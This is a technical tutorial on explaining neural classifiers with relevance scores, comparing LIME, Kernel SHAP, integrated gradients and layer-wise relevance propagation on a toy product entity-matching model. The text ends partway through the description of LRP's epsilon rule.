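# Relevance scores for parts of the input as explanations of neural classifiers, compared with LIME and SHAP

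## What does it mean to explain a prediction by scoring parts of the input?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. They are most needed for neural networks, whose outputs depend on millions or billions of learned weights that nobody can interpret directly. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, run the model on many altered copies of the input and use only its outputs. Other methods compute the scores from values inside the network, and a few models have a built-in component that produces them along with the prediction.

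### One signed number per part

A classifier assigns an input to a class. Most classifiers compute a score, often between 0 and 1, and then compare it with a threshold. For example, a spam filter with a threshold of 0.5 sends an email to the spam folder whether the email scores 0.51 or 0.83. The score therefore holds more information than the decision, and attribution methods usually divide up the score among the parts of the input.

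A model $f$ turns an input $x$ with $d$ features into a number $f(x)$, and an attribution method returns $d$ numbers, one per feature (notation from *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey, 2026). For the email, a method might give "prize" +0.4 and "invoice" −0.1, meaning that "prize" raised the spam score and "invoice" lowered it. These numbers are usually shown as a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common colouring, in which red marks features that raise the output and blue marks features that suppress it.

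A relevance score is a signed number assigned to one part of the input, called a unit. A unit can be a word, a group of words, a pair of words from different places in the input, or a whole field of a database record. The definition doesn't specify which to use, and the choice can change the explanation substantially.

A contribution must also be measured relative to a reference input, or baseline, which Sarpong and Commey write as $x'$. Most of the methods they survey are designed to divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the parts of the input. The baseline might be a vector of zeros, the average of the data or a blurred copy of an image; for text it can be an empty text. If the spam filter gives an empty email 0.2, then the difference to divide among the words of the email that scored 0.83 is 0.63. Completeness is the property that the relevance scores add up to exactly this difference,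 and not all methods have it.

The word "attribution" is used both for an input's contribution to the output and for the output's sensitivity to that input, and the two are easy to confuse. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, give the effect of a small change, so an extra euro adds far more to the capital if it goes into $x_2$. But if someone puts 1,000 euros into $x_1$ and 20 into $x_2$, then 1,050 euros of the final capital come from $x_1$ and only 200 from $x_2$. These contributions are the derivatives multiplied by the amounts invested, with zero investment as the baseline, and they rank the two investments in the opposite order from the derivatives alone.

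### Local, post hoc, faithful

Relevance scores are a local explanation in the sense that most of the field uses, for instance Barlaug (2021), in *LEMON*, a paper on explaining matching models: they account for one prediction, whereas a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. (Ancona and colleagues use the same two words for something else. For them the derivatives in the investment example are a "local" attribution and the amounts a "global" one, although both concern a single input.)

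Barlaug also separates post hoc explanations from intrinsically interpretable models. A post hoc method explains an existing model that has no built-in way of explaining its outputs. In an intrinsically interpretable model, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree, the decision procedure serves as the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that a model is interpretable just because it is described that way. Their example is attention, the weights by which a language model mixes information from different words. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output.

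The same paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose a model classifies two cameras as identical only because their prices match. An explanation that puts all the weight on the price is faithful, though most readers will find it silly. Highlighting the model number instead would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this kind of explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

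### Many names for the same number

Papers call the number attached to a unit its "relevance", "attribution", "saliency", "importance", "impact" or "contribution", often with no difference in meaning. Ancona and colleagues note that an attribution value is "sometimes also called 'relevance' or 'contribution'". *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes feature attribution methods as giving each input variable its "contribution or impact", and calls the results relevance scores. Jacovi and Goldberg found the terms for faithfulness just as inconsistent, with alternatives including "fidelity", "trustworthiness" and "accountability".

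Saliency maps, in their original form, use the absolute value of the derivative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and assigns a relevance to every neuron along the way, not only to the inputs.

LRP assigns one number to each input feature. Ancona et al. and Sarpong and Commey both class it as an attribution method, and the survey lists it next to LIME and SHAP. Comparing relevance scores with LIME and SHAP scores is therefore a comparison within one family of methods. These methods can differ in how they compute the number, what baseline they measure against, and which units they score.

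### Entity matching

Entity matching, or entity resolution, is the task of classifying two records as a "match" or "non-match" according to whether they refer to the same real-world thing. Shops do it when they merge product catalogues, and libraries do it when they merge bibliographies. Barlaug gives an example from a benchmark that combines Walmart and Amazon listings, in which two records with nearly the same words in the title both describe a tinted Belkin case for an iPod touch. One has the model number f8z646ttc01 and the other f8z646ttc02, and the only definitive difference between the products is the colour.

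Such cases are common with products. Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026) point out in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* that "128GB" and "256GB" indicate two different products, whereas "Jon" and "John" usually refer to the same person.

A matcher is a classifier for this task. It takes a pair of records and returns a match score between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a decision. According to Barlaug, most matchers use a threshold of 0.5, though some researchers tune it on held-out data. The matcher rarely scores every possible pair, because two catalogues of 10,000 products each give 100 million pairs. A step called blocking, which takes little compute, first removes the obvious non-matches and leaves the candidate pairs.

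Relevance scores are awkward to apply when a classifier decides whether two records match, because the evidence lies in an agreement between two words. In a film review, the word "horrible" counts against the film more or less by itself, but "sony" in the left-hand record is evidence for a match only if the right-hand record has it too. A method that scores words one at a time still has to assign that evidence to individual words.

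Most research on explaining matchers uses the same 13 datasets, which were used to evaluate DeepMatcher, an early neural matcher. *The Magellan Data Repository* (Das, Doan and colleagues) lists them among the collections of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The smallest has 450 candidate pairs of beers, and the largest has 112,632 pairs of companies. Some datasets are structured, with clean fields, and some are textual, with long descriptions. Four are "dirty" copies of structured datasets, with values moved into the wrong field. People labelled the pairs by hand after blocking. *Deep Entity Matching with Pre-Trained Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of matches ranges from 9.4% for Walmart-Amazon to 25% for the companies.

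Accuracy is misleading with so few matches, because a program that always returns "non-match" is right on over 90% of the Walmart-Amazon pairs. Researchers therefore report F1, which is zero for such a program. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of declared matches that are real) and recall (the share of real matches that the matcher finds).

### From DeepMatcher to language models

Mudgal, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepMatcher in *Deep Learning for Entity Matching*. They compared four neural designs with Magellan, an older learning-based system, and found no gain on structured records but large gains on textual and dirty ones. Two years later Li and colleagues presented Ditto, which writes both records as one string, with markers for field names and values, and fine-tunes a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa to classify the string. On the dirty version of Walmart-Amazon,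 Ditto reached an F1 of 85.7, compared with 53.8 for the best earlier system. On DBLP-ACM, a structured set of publications, the best earlier F1 was already 98.5, and Ditto reached 99.0.

Large language models can now match records from a written instruction, without training on labelled pairs. In *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 did as well as or better than matchers trained on thousands of examples. The trained matchers also did worse on unfamiliar data. On one product dataset, Ditto models trained on other datasets scored 36 to 56 F1 points lower than a Ditto model trained on that dataset. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), the strongest language models reach 98 to 99% F1 on records from a sanctions database, compared with 91% for the rule-based system in production use.

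Results on product data vary more. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 on Abt-Buy, a set of product descriptions, for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of camera listings, the two larger models scored 0.95 or above, and Llama scored 0.62.

Fine-tuning still helps. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) chose nine datasets to avoid easy ones, and found an average F1 of 73.2 for Ditto, 82.0 for GPT-4.1-mini prompted with an instruction, and 87.7 for a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. Language models also take a lot of computation to run, which matters for any explanation method that has to query the matcher hundreds of times per pair.

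A language model that outputs "yes" or "no" gives no match score, so an attribution method has no score to divide among the parts of the input. The usual solution, which Zhang and colleagues mention, is to derive a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the two words, but this requires access to those probabilities. DeepMatcher and Ditto produce a score directly. Although both are out of date as matchers, much of the evidence about explanations comes from them or from close relatives. Barlaug, for example, ran his tests on a random forest and on a Ditto model that contains a very small language model.

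### A toy matcher

None of these systems is simple enough to check an explanation by hand. A made-up matcher is. It looks at two things only, whether the records share a brand and whether they share a model code:

$$\text{score} = 0.1 + 0.2 \cdot [\text{same brand}] + 0.6 \cdot [\text{same model code}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A missing word never counts as shared. The threshold is 0.5.

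| Same brand | Same model code | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 | non-match |
| yes | no | 0.3 | non-match |
| no | yes | 0.7 | match |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | match |

The model code determines every decision in the table. The brand never changes a decision, but it always changes the score by 0.2, so an explanation of the score should give the brand some credit, while an explanation of the decision alone might not need to.

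Pair A consists of the records "sony dsc100" and "sony dsc100", which share both brand and code, and its score is 0.9. Pair B consists of "sony dsc100" and "nikon d5", which share neither, and its score is 0.1.

Two empty records also get 0.1, the same score as pair B, so with the empty input as the baseline there is no difference in score to divide among pair B's words. Deleting any of its words doesn't change the score, although a person explaining why the records do not match would point to the two brands and the two codes.

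Pair A scores 0.8 more than an empty input. In the formula, 0.2 of this comes from the agreement on the brand and 0.6 from the agreement on the code, but each agreement involves two of the input's four words. Deleting either "sony" lowers the score by 0.2, and deleting either "dsc100" lowers it by 0.6, so the four losses add up to 1.6, twice the total gain. Adding each word on its own to an empty input gives every word a score of zero, because a single word has nothing to match. A method therefore needs another way to divide the 0.8 among the four words.

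## How do LIME and SHAP score each word?

LIME and SHAP compute each word's score from how the model's output changes on copies of the input with some words missing, called perturbations. They weight these copies differently, and that alone changes the scores on pair A. Because both methods use only the model's outputs, they work for any classifier that returns a number, including one behind a paid interface.

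### Removing one word at a time

Occlusion is the simplest method of this kind. It removes a word, runs the model again, and takes the drop in the output as that word's relevance score:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without word } i)$$

Occlusion needs $d+1$ runs for a text of $d$ words. On pair A, its scores are the losses already worked out, 0.2 for each "sony" and 0.6 for each "dsc100". They add up to 1.6, twice the 0.8 to be explained. Each score is the correct loss for removing that word alone. But the brands agree only while both copies of "sony" are present, so occlusion gives each copy full credit for the agreement.

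Occlusion can also give too little credit. Suppose a spam filter adds 0.4 to the score of any email that contains "prize" or "winner", and nothing extra for having both. In an email with both words, removing either one doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives both zero. A method has to remove several words at once to find the 0.4.

### LIME fits a simple model to many altered copies

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME approximates the classifier near one input with a surrogate model that people can read, usually a linear one. The surrogate's coefficients are the relevance scores.

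LIME first represents the text as a binary vector $z'$ with one entry per word, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is removed. The explanation uses only this vector, though the classifier may use other features, such as embeddings.

Next, LIME makes random copies of the text with words removed. For each copy, the standard text version draws the number of words to remove, with every number from 1 to $d$ equally likely, and then picks that many words at random (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). By default, LIME makes 5,000 copies and runs the classifier on each one.

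Copies close to the original should count for more, so each copy $z$ gets a weight from a distance kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. In the text version, the weight depends only on the share of words removed. For a four-word text at the default width, a copy with one word missing has a weight of 0.87. The weight falls to 0.50 with two words missing, 0.14 with three, and 0.0003 for an empty copy.

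LIME then looks for the surrogate $g$ that best reproduces the classifier's outputs on the weighted copies:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The sum is the weighted squared error, $G$ is the set of linear models, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set $\Omega$ to zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ words and to infinity otherwise. Trying every set of $K$ words would take too long, so LIME picks the words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits the model on those words by least squares. With $K=2$, the explanation of pair A would list the two codes and leave out the brand.

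Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which readers could not have detected from its accuracy alone.

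### LIME's scores for pair A depend on the kernel

Pair A has four words, so there are 16 possible copies, from the complete pair to the empty one. If all 16 count equally, the best linear fit gives 0.1 to each brand word and 0.3 to each code word. If the kernel is so narrow that only the original and the four single removals count, the fit gives 0.2 and 0.6, the same as occlusion. At the default kernel width, Mardaoui and Garreau's closed-form solution gives about 0.08 and 0.37.

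| Copies that count | Each brand word | Each code word | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and single removals only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Default kernel | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| All 16 equally | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The matcher is the same in every row, but the scores change because the words act jointly. The matcher adds 0.2 for the brand only when both copies of "sony" are present. A linear surrogate has no term for this interaction, so it has to approximate it with a fixed amount for each copy, and the best amount depends on how often the other copy is present.

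The left-hand "sony" is present in eight of the 16 copies, and four of those eight also have the right-hand "sony". On average, then, the copies with the left-hand "sony" score 0.1 higher than the copies without it. In copies close to the original, the right-hand "sony" is nearly always present, so the left-hand one adds almost the full 0.2.

The default kernel gives the brand words even less than 0.1. In Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, a joint effect also changes the coefficients of words that have no part in it. This spillover is large enough to matter in a text of only four words, where the agreement on the code lowers each brand word's coefficient by about 0.05. When the kernel is wide, the spillover shrinks as the text gets longer.

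None of the three surrogates reproduces the matcher's score for every input. The surrogate fitted to all 16 copies scores pair A at 0.7, while the matcher scores it at 0.9. The surrogate fitted to single removals gives pair A the same score as the matcher, but it scores an empty pair at −0.7, which isn't a possible match score.

(These calculations give each of the four words its own switch. The standard text version of LIME removes every occurrence of a word together, so on pair A written as one text it would have only two switches. It would then give "sony" 0.2 and "dsc100" 0.6, which do add up to 0.8. That only works when both records contain exactly the same string.)

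Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative score with a narrow kernel and a positive score with a wider one. Barlaug found LIME's usual neighbourhood too large for entity matching, where single words tend to matter more than in ordinary text classification, and capped the number of words removed.

Random sampling also makes the scores vary, since two runs on the same long text use different copies. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores converge as the number of copies grows, but their proof requires a number of copies that rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME variants, treats instability as one of the main problems the variants try to fix.

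### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) scores each word using a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members when they earn more together than separately. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the words as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

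Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ words and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the gain from adding word $i$ to the words in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$ if all the words are added in random order. A word's Shapley value is therefore its average gain over all possible orders.

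Pair A's four words can be added in 24 orders. The left-hand "sony" raises the score by 0.2 in the 12 orders where it comes after the right-hand "sony", and by nothing in the other 12, so its Shapley value is 0.1. By the same reasoning, each "dsc100" gets 0.3. The four values add up to 0.8.

The rule follows from four properties, or axioms, and no other rule satisfies all of them:

- Completeness (game theorists call it efficiency): the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
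- Symmetry: two words that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a word that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two models, its scores are the sums of their scores.

For pair A, we can derive the scores from the axioms without any averaging. By linearity, we can explain the matcher's brand term and code term separately. In the brand term, the code words are dummies, so they get zero. The two copies of "sony" are symmetric, so they get equal scores. By completeness, these add up to 0.2, so each copy gets 0.1.

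Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different set of properties. One is consistency, which means that a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. They show that LIME with its usual kernel doesn't give Shapley values, so it must violate completeness, consistency or both. On pair A it violates completeness, because its scores add up to about 0.90 and the difference to explain is 0.8.

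This is a good argument for Shapley values if the aim is to divide up a total, but a weaker one if the aim is to predict the effect of an edit. Deleting one "sony" from pair A lowers the score by 0.2, the same as its occlusion score. A user who reads the Shapley value of 0.1 as the effect of a deletion will underestimate that effect by half.

### Kernel SHAP

Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of words. That takes 16 runs for pair A, but over a million for a text of 20 words. Lundberg and Lee found that a LIME-style regression returns the same values, provided that it has no complexity penalty and uses this weight for a copy with $|z'|$ of the $d$ words present:

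$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

This method is called Kernel SHAP. With four words, a copy that keeps one or three words has a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the complete input, so their weights are treated as infinite. This forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both, which guarantees completeness.

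LIME gives a copy less weight the more words it is missing, whereas Kernel SHAP gives a nearly empty copy as much weight as a nearly complete one. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that take both images and text, gives the intuition that a single item's effect is easiest to see in very small and very large subsets. Half of Kernel SHAP's evidence about pair A therefore comes from copies that hardly resemble pair A, so Kernel SHAP isn't local in LIME's sense.

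For longer texts, Kernel SHAP samples subsets, so its results are estimates. Both methods normally call the model hundreds or thousands of times per explanation. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 calls per explanation. At that rate, explaining 50 GPT-4o predictions takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100. Explaining 10,000 candidate pairs from two product catalogues would take ten million queries.

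### What does it mean to remove a word?

The formulas above assume that $v(S)$ is known, but most models have no way to treat a word as unknown. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and Lundberg (2020) classify explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. The Shapley axioms determine only how to summarise each feature's influence.

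A method can delete a word, replace it with a placeholder, or replace it with a word drawn at random from the data. Each choice sets a different baseline, and pair A shows how much depends on it. For random replacement, suppose that half the cameras in a catalogue are Sony and half are Nikon, and that no two randomly drawn codes agree. For the placeholder, suppose that the matcher treats it as an ordinary word, so that two placeholders count as an agreement. The Shapley values are then:

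| How a word is removed | Baseline score | Each brand word | Each code word | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Replaced at random | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Replaced with a placeholder | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With random replacement, two random cameras share a brand half the time, so a shared brand is weaker evidence of a match. With the placeholder, the two baseline records are identical. The matcher gives them the same score as pair A, so there is no difference in score to explain.

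The choice between deletion and random replacement matters just as much for pair B, the non-match. Under deletion, every subset of its words scores 0.1, so occlusion, LIME and SHAP all give every word zero. Under random replacement, the codes still get zero, but "sony" and "nikon" get −0.05 each, because two random cameras would have an even chance of sharing a brand and these two don't.

A method that replaces words at random can draw each replacement independently, or draw only words that fit the ones still present. Sarpong and Commey call these the marginal and the conditional value function, and note that they agree only if the features are statistically independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, but Kernel SHAP usually assumes independence because it is easier to compute. If only Sony makes a dsc100, independent drawing will sometimes produce a "nikon dsc100",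 a camera that doesn't exist. Conditional drawing will always put "sony" back, so removing the word has no effect while "dsc100" is present, even though this matcher compares brands. I don't think either version is the correct choice in general, because they measure different things.

### Removal produces text the model was never trained on

LIME scores each word using the classifier's predictions on copies of the sentence with words deleted. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these predictions are unreliable, because the classifier learned from natural sentences and deletion can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad".

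Many researchers instead use a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does this with large language models and describes it as a way to cancel a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this works for every model. The mask token appeared constantly in its model's training data, so for that model the token signals missing information. Autoregressive models, which learn by predicting the next word and include most chatbots, have no such token, and a blank or padding symbol is a strange input for them.

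*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks the model's attention to a word instead of deleting it from the text, which also keeps the other words in their original positions. This requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work for models available only through an API.

In LIME-LLM, Mihaila and colleagues have a language model fill the gaps with fluent text. Half of the copies are written to keep the predicted class and half to change it, and 20 copies are enough for one explanation. They measured how well the scores separated words that people had marked as important from other words, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On film-review sentences, LIME-LLM reached 0.68, compared with about 0.51 for ordinary LIME.

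That is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness, because the standard was human judgement. The team had also tuned its prompts on examples with marked words. Filling the gap left by a removed word also changes what the score measures. If "great" replaces "terrible", the score measures the difference between those two words, which is larger than the difference between "terrible" and no word.

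Realistic replacements don't necessarily make explanations more stable either. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten explanations for each of 100 images and scored how well their rankings of the top regions agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, and two versions that filled the removed regions with generated content scored 0.852 and 0.723.

### Fewer model calls and steadier scores

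Sampling subsets in pairs improves the estimates with little extra computation. Each copy of the input is paired with one that keeps exactly the words the first one lacks. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that Kernel SHAP with paired sampling gives exact results if no more than two features act jointly. In Pair A, which meets this condition, the left-hand "sony" adds nothing to the classifier's output when the input is otherwise empty and 0.2 when the other three words are present. The average of the two is its Shapley value, 0.1.

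Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps in general. Any $v$ splits into an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}$$

Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing keeps the even part from affecting the fit. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows that paired Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model, gives the same estimates as fitting a model that also includes a term for every pair of features.

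Fumagalli and colleagues built OddSHAP, an estimator that fits only the odd part and includes some larger joint effects. They tested it on DistilBERT, a small language model, with 14 features and 1,440 of the 16,384 possible subsets. Averaging over random orders of arrival gave a mean squared error 13 times OddSHAP's, and a refined version of Kernel SHAP gave 1.7 times OddSHAP's. A competitor that uses decision trees had an error about a third lower than OddSHAP's. OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tasks.

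*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to choose each new pair of subsets, picking the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. On average, choosing pairs this way saves more time than it takes once a model call lasts a tenth of a second, provided that a few thousand calls are enough.

Liu and colleagues run the perturbations on a small, cheap model instead of the expensive one. They use the small model only if it passes a statistical test on the task and agrees with the expensive model on the prediction being explained. The resulting explanations kept over 90% of the fidelity of the originals at about 11% of the cost, where fidelity means how well the surrogate predicts the expensive model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Entity matching may be harder. Llama 3.1 8B did far worse than the larger models on the camera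 listings, so the small and large models must disagree on many pairs there, and those pairs would get no cheap explanation.

Language models add another source of instability, because $v(S)$ can change when the same prompt produces different outputs on different runs. *llmSHAP* (2025) stores the output for each subset and reuses it, which restores completeness, symmetry and the dummy property. The stored outputs are still one random draw, so a fresh run could give different scores.

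More calls reduce sampling error, but a linear surrogate still has no term for joint effects. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared a linear surrogate with one made of many small decision trees, which can represent such effects. On texts and captioned images with dozens to hundreds of features, the tree-based surrogate reproduced the models' outputs on new masked copies roughly 15 to 25% better. The linear one stopped improving as the number of calls grew. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many calls as its predecessor, *SPEX* (2025), which needs around 20,000 for an input with 100 features. ProxySPEX lists words and groups of words with a score for each, so for pair A it could assign 0.2 to the two copies of "sony" together instead of splitting it between them.

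## How are scores computed from inside a neural network?

Anyone with access to a network's weights can compute relevance scores by tracing one prediction backwards from the output to the words. This takes far fewer runs of the model than LIME or SHAP, but it requires a rule for dividing the relevance at each step. On pair A, a brand word's score varies between 0.1 and 0.2 depending on the rule.

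### The toy matcher as a network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two ReLU neurons are enough for the toy matcher:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.2\cdot\text{ReLU}(b_1 + b_2 - 1) + 0.6\cdot\text{ReLU}(c_1 + c_2 - 1)$$

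The input $b_1$ is 1 if the left-hand record contains "sony" and 0 if it doesn't. The input $b_2$ does the same for the right-hand record, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ do it for "dsc100". Because of the bias of −1, the first neuron is on only when both records contain "sony". Pair A still scores 0.9. (A matcher for a whole catalogue would need one such neuron for every brand and every code.)

Real models represent each word, or piece of a word, as a vector of numbers called an embedding. Methods that work inside the network give each number in the vector a score, then add up these scores to get a score for the word.

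### Gradient times input

Deep-learning software can compute the derivative of the output with respect to every input in one backward pass through the network. These derivatives form the gradient. Gradient times input multiplies each of them by the value of the input:

$$\text{score}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, such as the one with the two investments, this gives the exact contributions. In pair A both neurons are on, so the derivative is 0.2 for each brand word and 0.6 for each code word. All the inputs are 1, so these derivatives are also the scores, and they match the occlusion scores.

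Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) objected in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the gradient can also be zero for an input that clearly matters. For example, the part of the spam filter that adds 0.4 for "prize" or "winner" can be written as the network $0.4\cdot(1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - p - w))$, where $p$ is 1 if "prize" is present and $w$ is 1 if "winner" is present. With both words present, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so a small change to either input leaves the neuron off. Both words therefore get a score of zero, as they did under occlusion.

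### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. Their method averages the gradient over a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

On the path from an empty pair to pair A, all four inputs equal $\alpha$, so the brand neuron receives $2\alpha - 1$. It is off for the first half of the path and on for the second, so the gradient for each brand word is 0 and then 0.2, which averages to a score of 0.1. Each code word gets 0.3, and the four scores add up to 0.8. In the spam filter, the gradient for "prize" and "winner" is 0.4 for the first half of the path and 0 afterwards, so each word gets 0.2.

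Both totals are right because integrated gradients satisfies completeness. Adding up a function's slope along any path gives the total change between the path's ends, but different paths divide that total differently among the inputs. A path that switches the left-hand "sony" fully on before it starts to switch on the right-hand one gives the left copy 0 and the right copy 0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

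Shapley values also treat the inputs alike, by averaging each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be switched on. They agree with integrated gradients on pair A but not in general. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gives the whole value of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the line. The Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one method over the other "somewhat subjective".

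A program evaluates the gradient at several points along the line and takes the average. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check. With only five evenly spaced points, the scores on pair A do not add up to 0.8 as they should, a sign that the calculation needs more points.

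For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses an embedding of zeros as the baseline, although no text corresponds to that input. The paper's justification is that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. The paper uses this baseline to examine a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for. The scores correctly linked "how many" to a numeric answer, but they also linked the name "charles" to a yes-or-no answer, a quirk of the training data much like "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

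### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the output as the total relevance. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, layer by layer, until all of it reaches the input. The total should stay the same in every layer, a property known as conservation:

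$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Conservation alone doesn't determine how a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs, so LRP is a family of rules. Bach and colleagues point out that a neuron could divide its relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. This conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the output, so evidence against the prediction looks like evidence for it.

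**The basic rule** gives each input a share in proportion to what it contributed to the neuron's sum. If $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the whole sum including the bias, then

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Pair A's output of 0.9 splits into 0.2 for the brand neuron, 0.6 for the code neuron and 0.1 for the output's own bias. The brand neuron's sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, with 1 from each "sony" and −1 from the neuron's bias. Each "sony" therefore gets the neuron's full 0.2, and the bias gets −0.2. The neuron's relevance is conserved only if the bias's share is counted.

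Versions of LRP treat the bias differently. Bach and colleagues allow its share to be passed back to the inputs, and dividing the −0.2 equally would lower each "sony" score to 0.1. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies LRP to models that take images and text, leaves out the bias term because it carries no information about the particular input. In the toy matcher, though, the bias keeps the neuron off until both copies of "sony" are present.

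**The epsilon rule** prevents very large scores. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, the sum is 0.1, and the basic rule gives them 100 and −99 times the neuron's relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

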